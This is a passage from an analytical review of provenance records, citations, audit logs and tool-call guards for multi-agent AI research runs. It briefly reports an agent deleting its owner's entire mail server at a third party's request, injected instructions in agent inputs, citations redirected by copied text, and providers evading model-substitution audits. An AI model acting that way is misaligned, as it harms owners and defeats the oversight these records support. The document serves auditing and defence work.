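The evaluation shows that the graph can represent these questions and that a program can find a path for each. Souza and colleagues do not report how often the answers were right, how long the queries took, or how much the recording slowed the workflow. The queries about errors start after someone has noticed the error, and the "reasoning" in the second query is only the language model's own account.

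### Tracing the wrong revenue figure

With PROV's relations, the relevant part of the supplier run looks like this:

- The report `wasGeneratedBy` the drafting step, which `used` the researcher's notes.
- The notes `wasDerivedFrom` the 12% figure and the ranking.
- The ranking `wasGeneratedBy` the calculation tool, which `used` the 12% figure and the falls of four other companies.
- The 12% figure `wasDerivedFrom` the archive's copy of the filing, which gives revenue as 44 million.
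- The researcher and the writer each `actedOnBehalfOf` the planner, which `actedOnBehalfOf` the manager.

An investigator who doubts the revenue claim can follow the arrows from the report to the notes, then to the 12%, and then to the archive's copy, where the path ends. The restated filing is not in the graph because no agent fetched it, so the investigator has to find it elsewhere and add it as a later version of the same document. The investigator can then follow the arrows in reverse to see what the old copy affected. The 12%, the ranking, the notes and the report all depend on it and are suspect, but the figures for the other four companies are unaffected.

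The same graph is much less helpful for tracing the lawsuit claim. PROV-AGENT treats a model's response as one entity, and the writer's model produced the whole page in one response to a prompt that included the notes. The arrows therefore lead from the page as a whole to the filing, and a program that followed them would list the filing among the origins of every claim on the page, including the lawsuit claim, although the filing contains nothing about a lawsuit. To separate the claims, someone would have to divide the page into single statements and work out where each came from.

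An arrow in the graph also doesn't prove influence. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, states that its links describe how records are related, not what caused an agent to act. But its lineage view does flag missing required evidence, which would help with the gaps that unmarked tools leave in a graph.

Size is another problem. A run with dozens of calls, several agents and searches over thousands of documents produces a large graph, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that such graphs are hard to query quickly enough to affect a decision during the run. It suggests, among other options, keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. Investigators who work after the run can tolerate slower queries, so there is less reason to cut detail from the records they use.

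### Agents that belong to different organisations

Suppose the purchasing firm rents its researcher agent from a research company, and a data vendor runs the archive. Three organisations then hold parts of the audit trail, and none can directly search the others' databases.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to connect such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not itself a standard. This first version, from May 2026, is set to expire on 19 November 2026, and the field names in its examples are placeholders.

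In the draft, each participant records its own behaviour, and a shared "audit context" travels with every request. The context contains the run identifier, a pointer to the preceding event, the identity of whoever is acting, and the identity of whoever they are acting for. This extends ordinary tracing, which has no standard place for delegation or permissions. The proposal has four types of record:

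| Record type | What it captures | Example from the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals, and conversations between agents | The manager asks for a report on the supplier |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The archive delivers the older copy of the filing |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and for how long | The planner lets the researcher read filings until 15:00 |
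| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The manager allows the writer to send email as well as save drafts |

An auditor can use a sequence of authorization transitions to work out which permissions were in force at any moment, which matters because an agent's permissions can change several times during a run. For example, if the writer agent had no permission to send email at 14:00 but had it by 14:30, an auditor could not tell from a log of current permissions whether an email sent at 14:10 broke a rule.

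Several organisations assign the identifiers. The purchasing firm's software would presumably create the run identifier, since the run starts there. Each participant numbers its own records, and each organisation issues identities to its own agents. A delegation chain is an ordered list of these identities. Participants may add to it but must not remove or reorder earlier entries.

The vendor's records are especially valuable to an investigator. The draft calls for tools and services to record each request as they received it, rather than as the agent reported it. If the researcher agent's log shows a request for the latest filing, the vendor's record can confirm or contradict it. The draft also stores records separately from the agents they cover, and adds ways to prove where a record came from and when it existed. Whether these measures make the records trustworthy is a separate problem.

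The scheme is weakest on who is responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the records to be connected through everyone's consistent use of the same identifiers, with no central component to match them up. If the research company's software drops the run identifier, the vendor's records still exist, but nobody can easily connect them to the report. The Singapore report's proposal to make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible seems more practical, because the purchasing firm could then require its contractors to pass on the identifiers and test whether they do.

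Shared identifiers do not guarantee shared meanings either. Case proves that a check on whether a system treats versions of one document consistently can pass at first and fail later, even if the records it examined have not changed. This happens when new history reveals that two of those records refer to the same thing. Joining the records of two firms can add such history, since the vendor's records may identify one filing as a revision of another.

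Joining records across organisations also exposes information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that a run identifier passed through several companies reveals that a larger piece of work exists and roughly how big it is, while the delegation chain reveals who took part. The data vendor might learn, for example, that a named manager was investigating a particular supplier. They suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless code whenever a request leaves an organisation, and keeping the key in that organisation's own store. An outside investigator would then need the purchasing firm's cooperation to read the chain, which is a problem if the complaint is about that firm. Their draft also has no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all collude.

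### Harm that no single party designed

A joined record shows how the parts of a run fitted together, which matters because the fault may lie in the combination. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that each component of an agent system can pass its own safety review while the combination breaks a rule. Nobody made the combination as a product, so each party can blame another.

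The supplier run could go wrong in this way. The vendor's archive supplies filings as companies first published them, as an archive should. The research company's agent tries a second source when the first denies it access, which is usually helpful. The writer agent, from a third company, leaves out the dates of sources to keep the page short. A reviewer could approve each of these practices on its own, but together they could give the purchasing committee an outdated figure with no sign of its age.

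Hu and colleagues want to measure each party's part in such a harm. They define the causal contribution of party *p* as

κ = Pr(harm | the run as it happened) − Pr(harm | the same run without *p*'s relevant decisions).

Suppose the outdated figure had a 90% chance of misleading the committee. A notice of the restatement from the vendor would have cut that chance to 10%, so the vendor's κ, the reduction in the chance of harm, is 0.8. If the writer had kept the dates, the chance would have been 30%, so the writer's developer has a κ of 0.6. A party's share of the responsibility is proportional to its κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. If both could have foreseen it, the vendor and the developer would bear responsibility in the ratio 4 to 3. Institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators or standards bodies, bear any responsibility the parties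 do not.

The definitions fix the ratio between the parties but not how much goes to institutions, because the institutional share is whatever remains. The measure fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If the archive and a second database had both supplied the figure of 44 million, removing either would have changed nothing, so both would have a κ of zero. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly, and suggest estimating it by replaying runs with something changed.

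Their experiments test only whether a run's failure can be predicted from its opening steps. The monitors they trained to do this did clearly better than chance on four sets of test tasks for agents. In a set of website tasks, for example, the estimated risk of failure was 51% for runs that, about a quarter of the way through, had reached a state marked by a badly aimed search query. Hu and colleagues used their own judgement to assign that state to the developer of the search skill. The monitors estimate only the first probability in the formula, so they cannot show what would have happened without the developer's decisions.

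They also consider the objection that provenance is expensive and favours large firms. They reply that a lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does. Even if so, small developers would still have to pay for the records. Their claim that provenance is the only viable basis for responsibility also seems too strong, because their own scheme can identify the responsible parties from a list of who maintains which component. The provenance record adds evidence about how much each party contributed.

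Better records may not settle who should answer for a harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sets out four conditions for placing responsibility with identifiable parties. Two of them are that nobody bears more than they could foresee and that all of the responsibility goes to someone. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, no such framework can satisfy all four conditions once agents are sufficiently autonomous and people and agents influence one another in a feedback loop. The institutional share in Hu and colleagues' scheme seems to be one way to avoid this problem, but it leaves some of the responsibility with no individual party.

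*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. A joined record could show who made the request, which agent carried it out, and that the framework's developers had given the agent unrestricted access to the computer's command line. It would not settle how to divide the blame between those developers and the company that trained the model.

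## The case for a source behind every claim

An investigator may read the joined records of an agent run, but the people who act on its output almost never will. The purchasing committee in the supplier example receives a single page. Its members cannot open the planner's log or the data vendor's, and few would have the time or training to read either. Claim-level citation, which puts a pointer to the source beside every claim, lets these readers check the claims they plan to rely on and ignore the rest.

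Readers don't need the log to judge whether a cited source supports a claim, so a supplier who disputes the report can check the revenue figure even if the purchasing firm has deleted its logs or refuses to release them.

A missing citation can be useful too. If a system cites a source wherever it has one, the uncited claim about the lawsuit stands out, and the manager knows to search the court records before dropping the supplier. This depends on the system citing consistently, because a reader learns little from one missing citation on a page where half the claims have none.

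The idea that a model's claims should have sources is older than research agents. In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues proposed judging a model's output by whether it was "attributable to identified sources", which roughly means that a reader could fairly put "according to this source" in front of it. In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, a set of tests for models that answer questions with citations. Developers have since applied the approach to agents that search the web and write long reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes citations as the primary way to verify the facts in such reports.

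### Splitting an answer into claims

Before attaching sources, a system has to divide the text into individual claims. Hirsch and colleagues split reports into sentences, because research agents usually cite sentence by sentence. They then use a language model to filter out sentences that don't need a citation.

Sentences are easy for a program to find, but many contain more than one claim. "Revenue fell 12%, the second steepest fall among five peers" combines a figure from a filing with a ranking from a calculation, and one citation to the filing would appear to cover both. Splitting the sentence solves this but can remove context. Nobody can check "it fell 12%" without knowing the company and the year. Tables are another difficulty. Hirsch and colleagues leave them out of their checks, although a report on a supplier could easily put its most important figures in one.

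### Citing while writing

The simplest method is for the agent to cite as it writes. The harness numbers the retrieved passages, and the model adds a passage's number after each sentence that relies on it. Developers can instruct the model to do this or train it to. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a research agent by scoring its practice reports and adjusting the model towards the reports that scored well. Half of the score came from criteria for the report's content, and a fifth from the quality of its citations, assessed claim by claim.

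With this method, the step that produces the citation has the documents available, and the system needs no second search. But the model generates the citation just as it generates the sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such a link "declared", meaning that the agent reported it, and treat it as the weakest kind. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four copied words were enough to redirect a citation. A model can also invent a web address, so Hirsch and colleagues compare each cited address with the trace's list of retrieved pages and remove any that aren't on it.

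Citations also go missing when one agent hands work to another. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four mistakes that an agent can make with the material it receives:

| Mistake | Meaning | Example from the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not fully support the sentence | The writer adds the lawsuit |
| Uncited input reliance | The input supports the sentence, but only with the help of parts that have no citation | The writer repeats the ranking from an uncited line in the notes |
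| Uncited output | The input has a citation and the sentence has none | The notes cite the filing for the 12%, and the writer drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has some of the citations it needs | The writer compares two companies and cites one company's filing |

"Hallucination" here means a sentence that the agent's input doesn't support, even if the lawsuit is real.

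Some citations remain after a handover between agents but point to the wrong thing. In MS-Agent, one of three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the final report sometimes cited the identifiers of another agent's notes instead of source documents. A reader without access to the run presumably couldn't open those notes.

### Finding a source afterwards

A system can also write first and look for sources later. A program searches for documents about each finished claim and attaches one that supports it. This works on any text, including claims from a model's memory. It may also expose errors, since a search for the supplier's revenue could find the restated filing that the researcher agent never saw.

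When the program fails, it is typically because it looks for sources that agree with the claim. If the original filing supports a fall of 12% and the restated one does not, the program may well cite the original. A search for the lawsuit might find only an anonymous post that repeats a rumour, and citing it would make the claim look much better founded than it is. A program that also searched for contradicting documents would be safer.

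Even a good source found this way had no influence on the report, so a reader who assumes the agent consulted it will be mistaken. Developers could prevent this mistake fairly easily by labelling such citations as later additions.

### Pointing to the exact passage

Few readers will search a 200-page filing for one figure, so a useful citation points to the exact passage. In one part of Hirsch and colleagues' checking procedure, a language model finds such passages by copying out every stretch of text that supports the sentence being checked. An ordinary program then verifies that each stretch appears word for word in the input, and the model judges in a separate call whether the stretches together support the sentence. If either check fails, the model tries again with a note on what went wrong, up to a fixed number of attempts.

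The word-for-word check is reliable because it involves no judgement, and the reader then has to compare only a line or two with the claim. But an exact quotation can mislead when taken out of context. If the words "revenue fell 12%" appear in a paragraph of the filing about one division, an accurate quotation could still be used to support a false claim about the whole company. Hirsch and colleagues therefore test extracts separately, by asking whether the full document supports them.

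### Removing inputs to measure influence

None of these methods shows which input the model actually relied on. To find that out, someone has to remove inputs and measure the change. Suppose the writer's model receives three passages and gives the sentence about revenue a probability of 0.8. Without the filing the probability drops to 0.1, and without either of the other passages it stays at 0.8. One measure of a passage's influence is

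influence = ln [ Pr(sentence | all passages) / Pr(sentence | all passages except this one) ].

The filing scores ln 8, or about 2.1, and the other two passages score zero.

This method has the advantage of testing the model's behaviour instead of relying on the model's account of it. Like Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution, it fails when either of two inputs would have been enough on its own, for example if a news article also gave the 12%. A tester can reduce this problem by removing passages in random groups and fitting a simple model to the results, as *ContextCite* does.

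This test can take a lot of computation, because the model has to process the input again for every removal. Many services also withhold the probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried the endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned probabilities. With the others, a tester would have to generate the answer many times and count how often the claim appears.

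### Documents, tool results and memory

A citation to a retrieved document needs an address, a date and a stored copy. With the address alone, a reader who opens the filing in June may find the restated figure of 46 million and conclude that the agent misread it. The fetch date suggests which version the agent saw, and a stored copy shows exactly what that version contained. Hirsch and colleagues take documents from the trace instead of downloading them again, because pages change, paywalls block access, and different download programs return different text. The record can also include a fingerprint of the copy, a short code computed from the text that will no longer match if someone alters the text.

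A citation for a tool result needs to include the tool's version, its arguments and its output. Anyone who has these can repeat the ranking calculation in seconds, so a well-recorded calculation may be easier to check than a document. But the arguments need sources of their own, because a citation that named only the calculation tool would not show the wrong figure that went into it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider the origin of arguments especially important because a legitimate tool can do harm when its inputs come from an unreliable source. Some results cannot be repeated. A live price feed may return a different number a minute later, and the stored output is then the only evidence of what the agent received.

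For a claim from the model's memory, the record can include only the model version. This shows which model produced the claim, but it is no evidence that the claim is true. The same applies even if the model's input included a document. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a claim that the model produced from its training does not derive from such a document.

The model version is still worth recording. If the purchasing firm learned that one version often invented lawsuits, it could find every report in which that version had supplied an unsourced claim. If the system cannot find a source for such a claim or leave it out, the report should label it as unsourced.

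### Testing which model a service runs

The model version in a record usually comes from the company that runs the model, and the user has no direct way to confirm it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* why a company might run a different model from the one it reports. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantised one, which stores its numbers with less precision. A company may also redirect requests to another model at busy times.

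In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that some "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, substitute different models for the ones they advertise. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and compared the responses of 24 endpoints from three of them with the characteristic patterns of known models. Eleven endpoints did not match the model they advertised. Zhang and colleagues stress that a match with a different model is evidence of which model an endpoint runs but does not prove it, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services.

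Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or whether they were quantised. Telling a model to call itself LLaMA often changed its answer. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to recognise a model's style, but these did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantised version.

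*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses statistical tests to compare many responses from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A substitute model becomes difficult to detect if the provider uses it for only a small share of requests. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send those to the genuine model.

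*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

1. The auditor sends the service about 200 different prompts and collects the responses.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, the auditor's copy of the model gives its surprisal, which is higher the less probable the token was. The program subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that point.
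3. The program adds up these differences to get S, adds up their expected variances to get V, and gives the response the score z = S/√V. A high score means that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write that response.
4. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The program therefore chooses the temperature, a setting for how random the model's choice of words is, that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero.
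5. The program counts the responses that still score above 3. It flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold, which the auditor has set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

For each of 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute answered 10% of the 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when requests used the provider's default settings, the test almost never detected an earlier version of the advertised Qwen model served from the developer's own platform. When this substitute answered 25% of the requests, the test detected it 7% of the time. When a different provider served the same earlier version, the test detected it 69% of the time at 10% substitution and 98% at 25%. A service that passes the test may therefore still be using a substitute.

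Other tests look for changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", record the probabilities of the possible first tokens of its reply, and compare the averages from two periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 for the method in *Model Equality Testing*. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for services that return only text, and reports trying it on 131 endpoints. The method finds inputs for which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the spread of responses. Neither method identifies the model, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

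These tests can add only a little to the record of a particular claim. *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so an outsider cannot use it on a model whose developer keeps them private. It also judges a batch of responses, and partial substitution cannot be detected from a single response, so no such test can establish which model wrote the sentence about the lawsuit. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that an outside auditor usually has to work after the event and without internal logs. The record can honestly include only the model name that the agent requested, the name that the service reported, and the date and result of the latest test.

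### Derived from a source that does not support it

A claim's record must also state how the source relates to the claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define nine relations, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Relation | When it holds | How to establish it | Example from the supplier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The source, taken as true, gives good enough reason to accept the claim | A person or model compares the two | 50 million and 44 million support a fall of 12% |
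| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | The same comparison | 44 million and 46 million for the same year |
| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes a claim unusable | The same comparison, plus dates and authority | The restated filing makes the 12% unusable |
| Derive | One content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another | Comparison of the contents, or the agent's own report | The 12% comes from the archive's copy of the filing |
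| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without something | Re-running the step, or tracking the flow of information | The calculation would have used a different number |
| Trigger | A step would not have happened without something | The log, if the software starts the step automatically; otherwise a re-run | The database's refusal leads to the archive search |
| Use | The harness supplied an artefact to a step | The log | The drafting step receives the notes |
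| Generate | A step produced an artefact | The log | The calculation produces the ranking |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | Version numbers, or inference | A corrected report replaces this one |

The difference between "derive" and "support" matters most for citations. Suppose the filing had contained "a customer has reserved the right to take legal action", and the writer agent had changed it to "a customer is suing the supplier". The claim would derive from the filing, and its citation would lead to the right sentence. The log would show that the agent opened the correct document, and a test by removal would confirm that the document influenced the claim. The claim would still lack support, because a customer who reserves a right has not yet sued. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the two sentences.

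Support can also exist without derivation, as with a filing that no agent opened.

A citation is only the agent's assertion that a source supports a claim, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues record it separately from the verdict of a person or program that checked it. They call a citation without such support a citation error, and support without a citation an attribution gap.

Their scheme also helps with a problem in the supplier run's provenance graph, which listed the filing as one of the origins of every claim on the page. A program can follow the recorded flow of content from a source to a claim and mark the pair as a "support-candidate". This label means that the source could have contributed to the claim, but the graph doesn't record whether the source supports it.

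But this marker doesn't appear when an agent adds its own citation, so there is no reminder to check that citation. The marker also stays in place after a check finds that a source doesn't support the claim, because none of the nine relations can record that result. A practical record therefore needs a separate field for the result of a check.

### Records for the three supplier claims

The revenue claim rests on a retrieved document:

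| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's revenue fell 12% in its latest financial year |
| Source | The original version of the annual filing, with its address in the vendor's archive |
| Dates | Published 12 February; fetched 3 March, 14:02 |
| Stored copy | The full text that the researcher agent received, with a fingerprint |
| Passage | The lines that give revenue of 50 million and then 44 million |
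| Citation | The writer cites the filing (declared) |
| Derivation | The claim derives from the passage (inferred by comparing the two) |
| Check | Supported: (50 − 44) / 50 = 12% |
| Added after the complaint | The restated filing gives 46 million, which contradicts the 44 million and invalidates the claim |

Before the complaint, this record would have passed every check. Whoever adds the last row should confirm that both figures are for the same year, since a revenue of 46 million in the following year would not contradict the other figure.

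The ranking rests on a tool result:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's fall in revenue is the second steepest among five companies |
| Source | The calculation tool, version 2.3 |
| Arguments | 15%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 2%, each with a pointer to its own source; the pointer for the 12% leads to the revenue claim |
| Output | Second of five, 3 March, 14:06 |
| Citation | None, which is an attribution gap |
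| Derivation | The claim derives from the tool's output (inferred by comparing the two) |
| Dependence | The call depends on the 12% (inferred by re-running the step with the corrected filing) |
| Check | Supported, if the arguments are right |
| Added after the complaint | The 12% is no longer usable; with 8% the supplier ranks third |

In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' scheme, derivation carries through a series of steps, so the ranking is derived from the archive's copy of the filing. Support does not carry through, so someone has to check it separately at each step. The most valuable entry here is the pointer from the 12% to the revenue claim, because a program can follow it and mark the ranking as suspect as soon as someone invalidates the revenue claim.

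The lawsuit claim has no source in the run:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer is suing the supplier |
| Source | None; probably the model's memory, since no retrieved document or tool output in the trace mentions a lawsuit |
| Producer | The writer agent's model: the name requested, the name reported by the service, and the version of the writer's instructions |
| Test of the service | The date and result of the latest test |
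| First appearance | The writer's draft, 3 March, 14:20 |
| Citation | None |
| Derivation | None found; the filing and the notes remain support-candidates because the drafting step received the notes |
| Check | Neither the filing nor the notes support the claim |
| Still to do | Search the court records |

Most of these entries come from the trace, so claim-level citation still requires some logging. The system has to record at least what it fetched, what its tools received and returned, and which model wrote each draft. But it doesn't have to keep every message between the agents, so it can record considerably less than a full audit log requires.

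The purchasing committee would see only a short line from each record. The line for the revenue claim could read "original filing, fetched 3 March" and link to the passage, and the line for the ranking could read "calculated from five filings" and link to the numbers. The accurate line for the lawsuit claim is "no source found". This is probably the most useful of the three, because it could prompt someone to search the court records before the committee drops the supplier.

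## The case for recording less

Most agent runs never lead to a complaint. If the purchasing firm produces a thousand supplier reports a year and has to investigate two of them, almost everything in its logs will go unread, but the firm will still have to store and protect it. Critics of comprehensive logging add that ordinary monitoring tools already record enough, and that firms would do better to prevent harmful actions than to document them. They also object that full logs cost too much and gather private data, trade secrets and passwords in one place.

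### Using the monitoring tools that firms already have

Companies that run agents usually monitor them already. Their engineers use traces and dashboards to find slow steps and failed calls. AgentOps, a 2024 survey by Dong, Lu and Zhu cited by Nian and colleagues, covers 17 such tools. Because engineers look at these tools every day, they soon notice when one stops recording. Nobody may open a separate audit log until a complaint arrives, so the same failure there could go unnoticed until the records are needed. If the monitoring tool isn't recording something, such as the messages between agents, the firm can often switch that on. A second system would then mostly add maintenance work, which the firm would probably do badly.

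The worry about empty logs is realistic. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. She has repeatedly asked companies for logs and been told three days later that they could not find them or had never stored them. LevelBlue sells help with such incidents, so she has some interest in stressing the problem, but she is describing cases she has seen.

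Her experience is also a reason not to rely on ordinary monitoring. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left a company and when. But companies keep these records only for a limited time, so they are often gone by the time her team arrives.

Nian and colleagues reply that a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals, who made each call, and any protection against alteration. They found nothing in AgentOps for assigning responsibility or protecting evidence, and the survey itself acknowledges that tools may miss links between steps. One two-year-old survey is weak evidence about a whole class of products.

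Most of these faults also seem fixable within the monitoring tool. A firm could add fields for approvals and requesters, stop discarding traces of consequential actions, keep the data for longer, and store a copy where its engineers can't edit it. So a firm may not need a second tool, but the first one's default settings are unlikely to be enough.

### Preventing harm instead of documenting it

Logging the leak of a customer database doesn't recover the data. If a guard had blocked the leak, there would be much less to investigate. A firm with a limited budget might therefore reasonably have its engineers work on the guard rather than on logging.

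*AgentTrust* (2026) presents a guard of this kind, which intercepts each tool call and compares it with 170 rules and seven known patterns of multi-step attack. When the guard blocks a call, it suggests a safer alternative. It passes ambiguous calls to a language model for a decision. The paper dismisses benchmarks that judge agents after the event as "too late", a criticism that applies at least as well to logs.

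*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for checking agents that belong to different organisations, describes a simulated attack in which a single request read private data from two offices that were supposed to stay separate. The system's log flagged the breach, but the attack succeeded as often as before because the flag "records the attack instead of blocking it".

The main reply is that guards make mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Sentry, a guard that looks for signs that an attacker has hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. In two sets of tests, it stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. A firm needs some record to find the attacks that got past the guard and to correct the mistaken blocks.

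Agent-Sentry also learns what normal behaviour looks like from past runs, so it couldn't work if nobody had recorded them.

Harm that builds up over several permitted steps is also hard for guards to catch. *AgentTrust* includes detectors for such sequences, but its tests evaluated one action at a time, so they couldn't measure how much the detectors help.

Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but point out that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it. They also argue that firms can both block and record, since software that inspects a tool call before it runs already has the call's arguments and the decision, and can log them.

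### What the checkpoint test shows

Aegis, their own group's tool, works this way and delays each call by a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the firm's rules, and writes a signed record of the decision. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a set that researchers had put together and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

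These samples are small, so they leave a lot of room for error. A checkpoint that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Even at 1.2%, an agent that made 100 harmless calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Which calls were tested matters more than how many. The harmless calls were database lookups, file reads, requests to outside services, and text processing. A firm would probably worry most about emails and payments, where a legitimate call and a harmful one can look almost the same. The attacks came from a prepared list, but a real attacker could keep rewording a call until it passed.

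Aegis delayed 95% of calls by less than 14.7 milliseconds, which is a larger share of a fast tool's running time than of a language model's. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a similar checkpoint, sets a stricter target. For 95% of calls, the delay should be no more than 5% of the tool's typical running time. Aegis would meet this target only for tools that take about 294 milliseconds or longer, which might include a web search but not reading a local file.

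*Mandato* has no results yet, but its test plan is a good list of what the Aegis test leaves open. The tests would measure the delay under heavy load and on recorded traffic from real use. They would also restart parts of the checkpoint mid-run and count the calls that went through without a log entry. Finally, they would measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they give up. This last measurement may matter most, because staff who face frequent false alarms tend to start approving everything.

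The test therefore shows that one piece of software can check calls and record them without much delay. It gives little evidence of how many attacks the checkpoint would stop in a working firm. It also supports recording what passes through the checkpoint, which is much less than the full text of everything the agent read.

### What full logs cost

Logs can grow quickly. Each call to a model usually includes everything that has happened so far, so a log that keeps the complete input of every call stores the same text repeatedly. If each of 100 steps adds 8 kilobytes of new text, the last input is 800 kilobytes and the log holds 8 + 16 + … + 800 kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. A firm also has to index, back up, guard and eventually delete the logs, and it benefits from them only if something goes wrong. A small firm has to build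 much the same system as a large one, with fewer runs over which to spread the expense.

Much of this growth is avoidable. A log that stores each new piece of text once and then refers to it by its fingerprint would need only 0.8 megabytes for the same 100 steps.

Log records are small, but the documents an agent retrieves can be much larger. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs of tool calls, reports that full protection adds 512 bytes per event, or about 1.5 megabytes for a run with 3,000 events. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes a checkpoint with a recorder attached, leaves tool responses and retrieved documents out of its storage figures. A 200-page filing might contain 600,000 characters, more than a thousand times the size of a 512-byte record. The storage a firm needs therefore depends mostly on whether it keeps the content as well as the record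 that something happened.

Delay is a weaker objection. The table compares Aegis with those designs and with *Agent Trust Infrastructure*. It also includes *AuditWeave* (2026), a recording library, and *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), which reports measurements of both a test version and a real product.

| System | What the researchers timed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The complete check of a tool call | 8.3 ms (median) |
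| *Proof of Execution* | The decision, the record and its protection, for one execution | About 2.7 ms |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for a request with one tool call | About 0.17 ms |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | One event with full protection | About 0.05 ms (median) |
| *AuditWeave* | One event in a hash chain | About 0.02 ms |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | One audit entry | 0.04–0.06 ms in memory; 6.3 ms (median) in the product's database |

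The last row suggests that laboratory figures can be too low by a factor of a hundred or more, because a working product must write its entries to a database. The 6.3-millisecond figure comes from only 20 measurements. Still, every figure in the table is small compared with a model call.

Relative overhead is less informative here than absolute delay. Recording an event with *AuditWeave* takes 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list, but the difference is about 22 microseconds. *Proof of Execution* added a roughly constant delay to each execution, which increased running time by 65.9% for the smallest workload in its tests and by 4.4% for batches of concurrent work.

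Nian and colleagues answer the cost objection partly by citing Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds, but that figure doesn't address storage. Selective recording, which they also suggest, would help more, as would storing short fingerprints instead of bulky content. The biggest expense may be staff, since people must decide what the log should contain, control who reads it and respond when someone asks for their data.

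### Private material in one place

The privacy objection is probably the strongest of the four. A company normally keeps its personnel files, contracts and customer records in separate systems with separate permissions. An agent may read from several of them in one run, and a full log copies what it read into a single store. Anyone who can open the log can then see material they could not have opened at its source, and a thief needs to break into only one system to get it.

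Advice to companies shows how much such a store could hold. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, recommends unalterable records of the user's inputs, the model's reasoning, its outputs, and every system and data source it accessed. Each item is reasonable by itself, but in the supplier run, together they might include the manager's private doubts about the supplier, the prices the firm pays, documents that the data vendor licenses for a fee, and the password for the filings database. The password could be recorded because agents often receive login details in their instructions.

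Making the log unalterable protects it as evidence, but it also preserves mistakes. If a customer's medical details are logged by accident, the firm may be unable to remove them without breaking that protection.

European data protection law favours recording less. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A possible future investigation is a rather weak purpose for keeping everything. Nian and colleagues concede the conflict between privacy and auditing, and say they have not worked out which privacy measures would still leave a log good enough for an audit.

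### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

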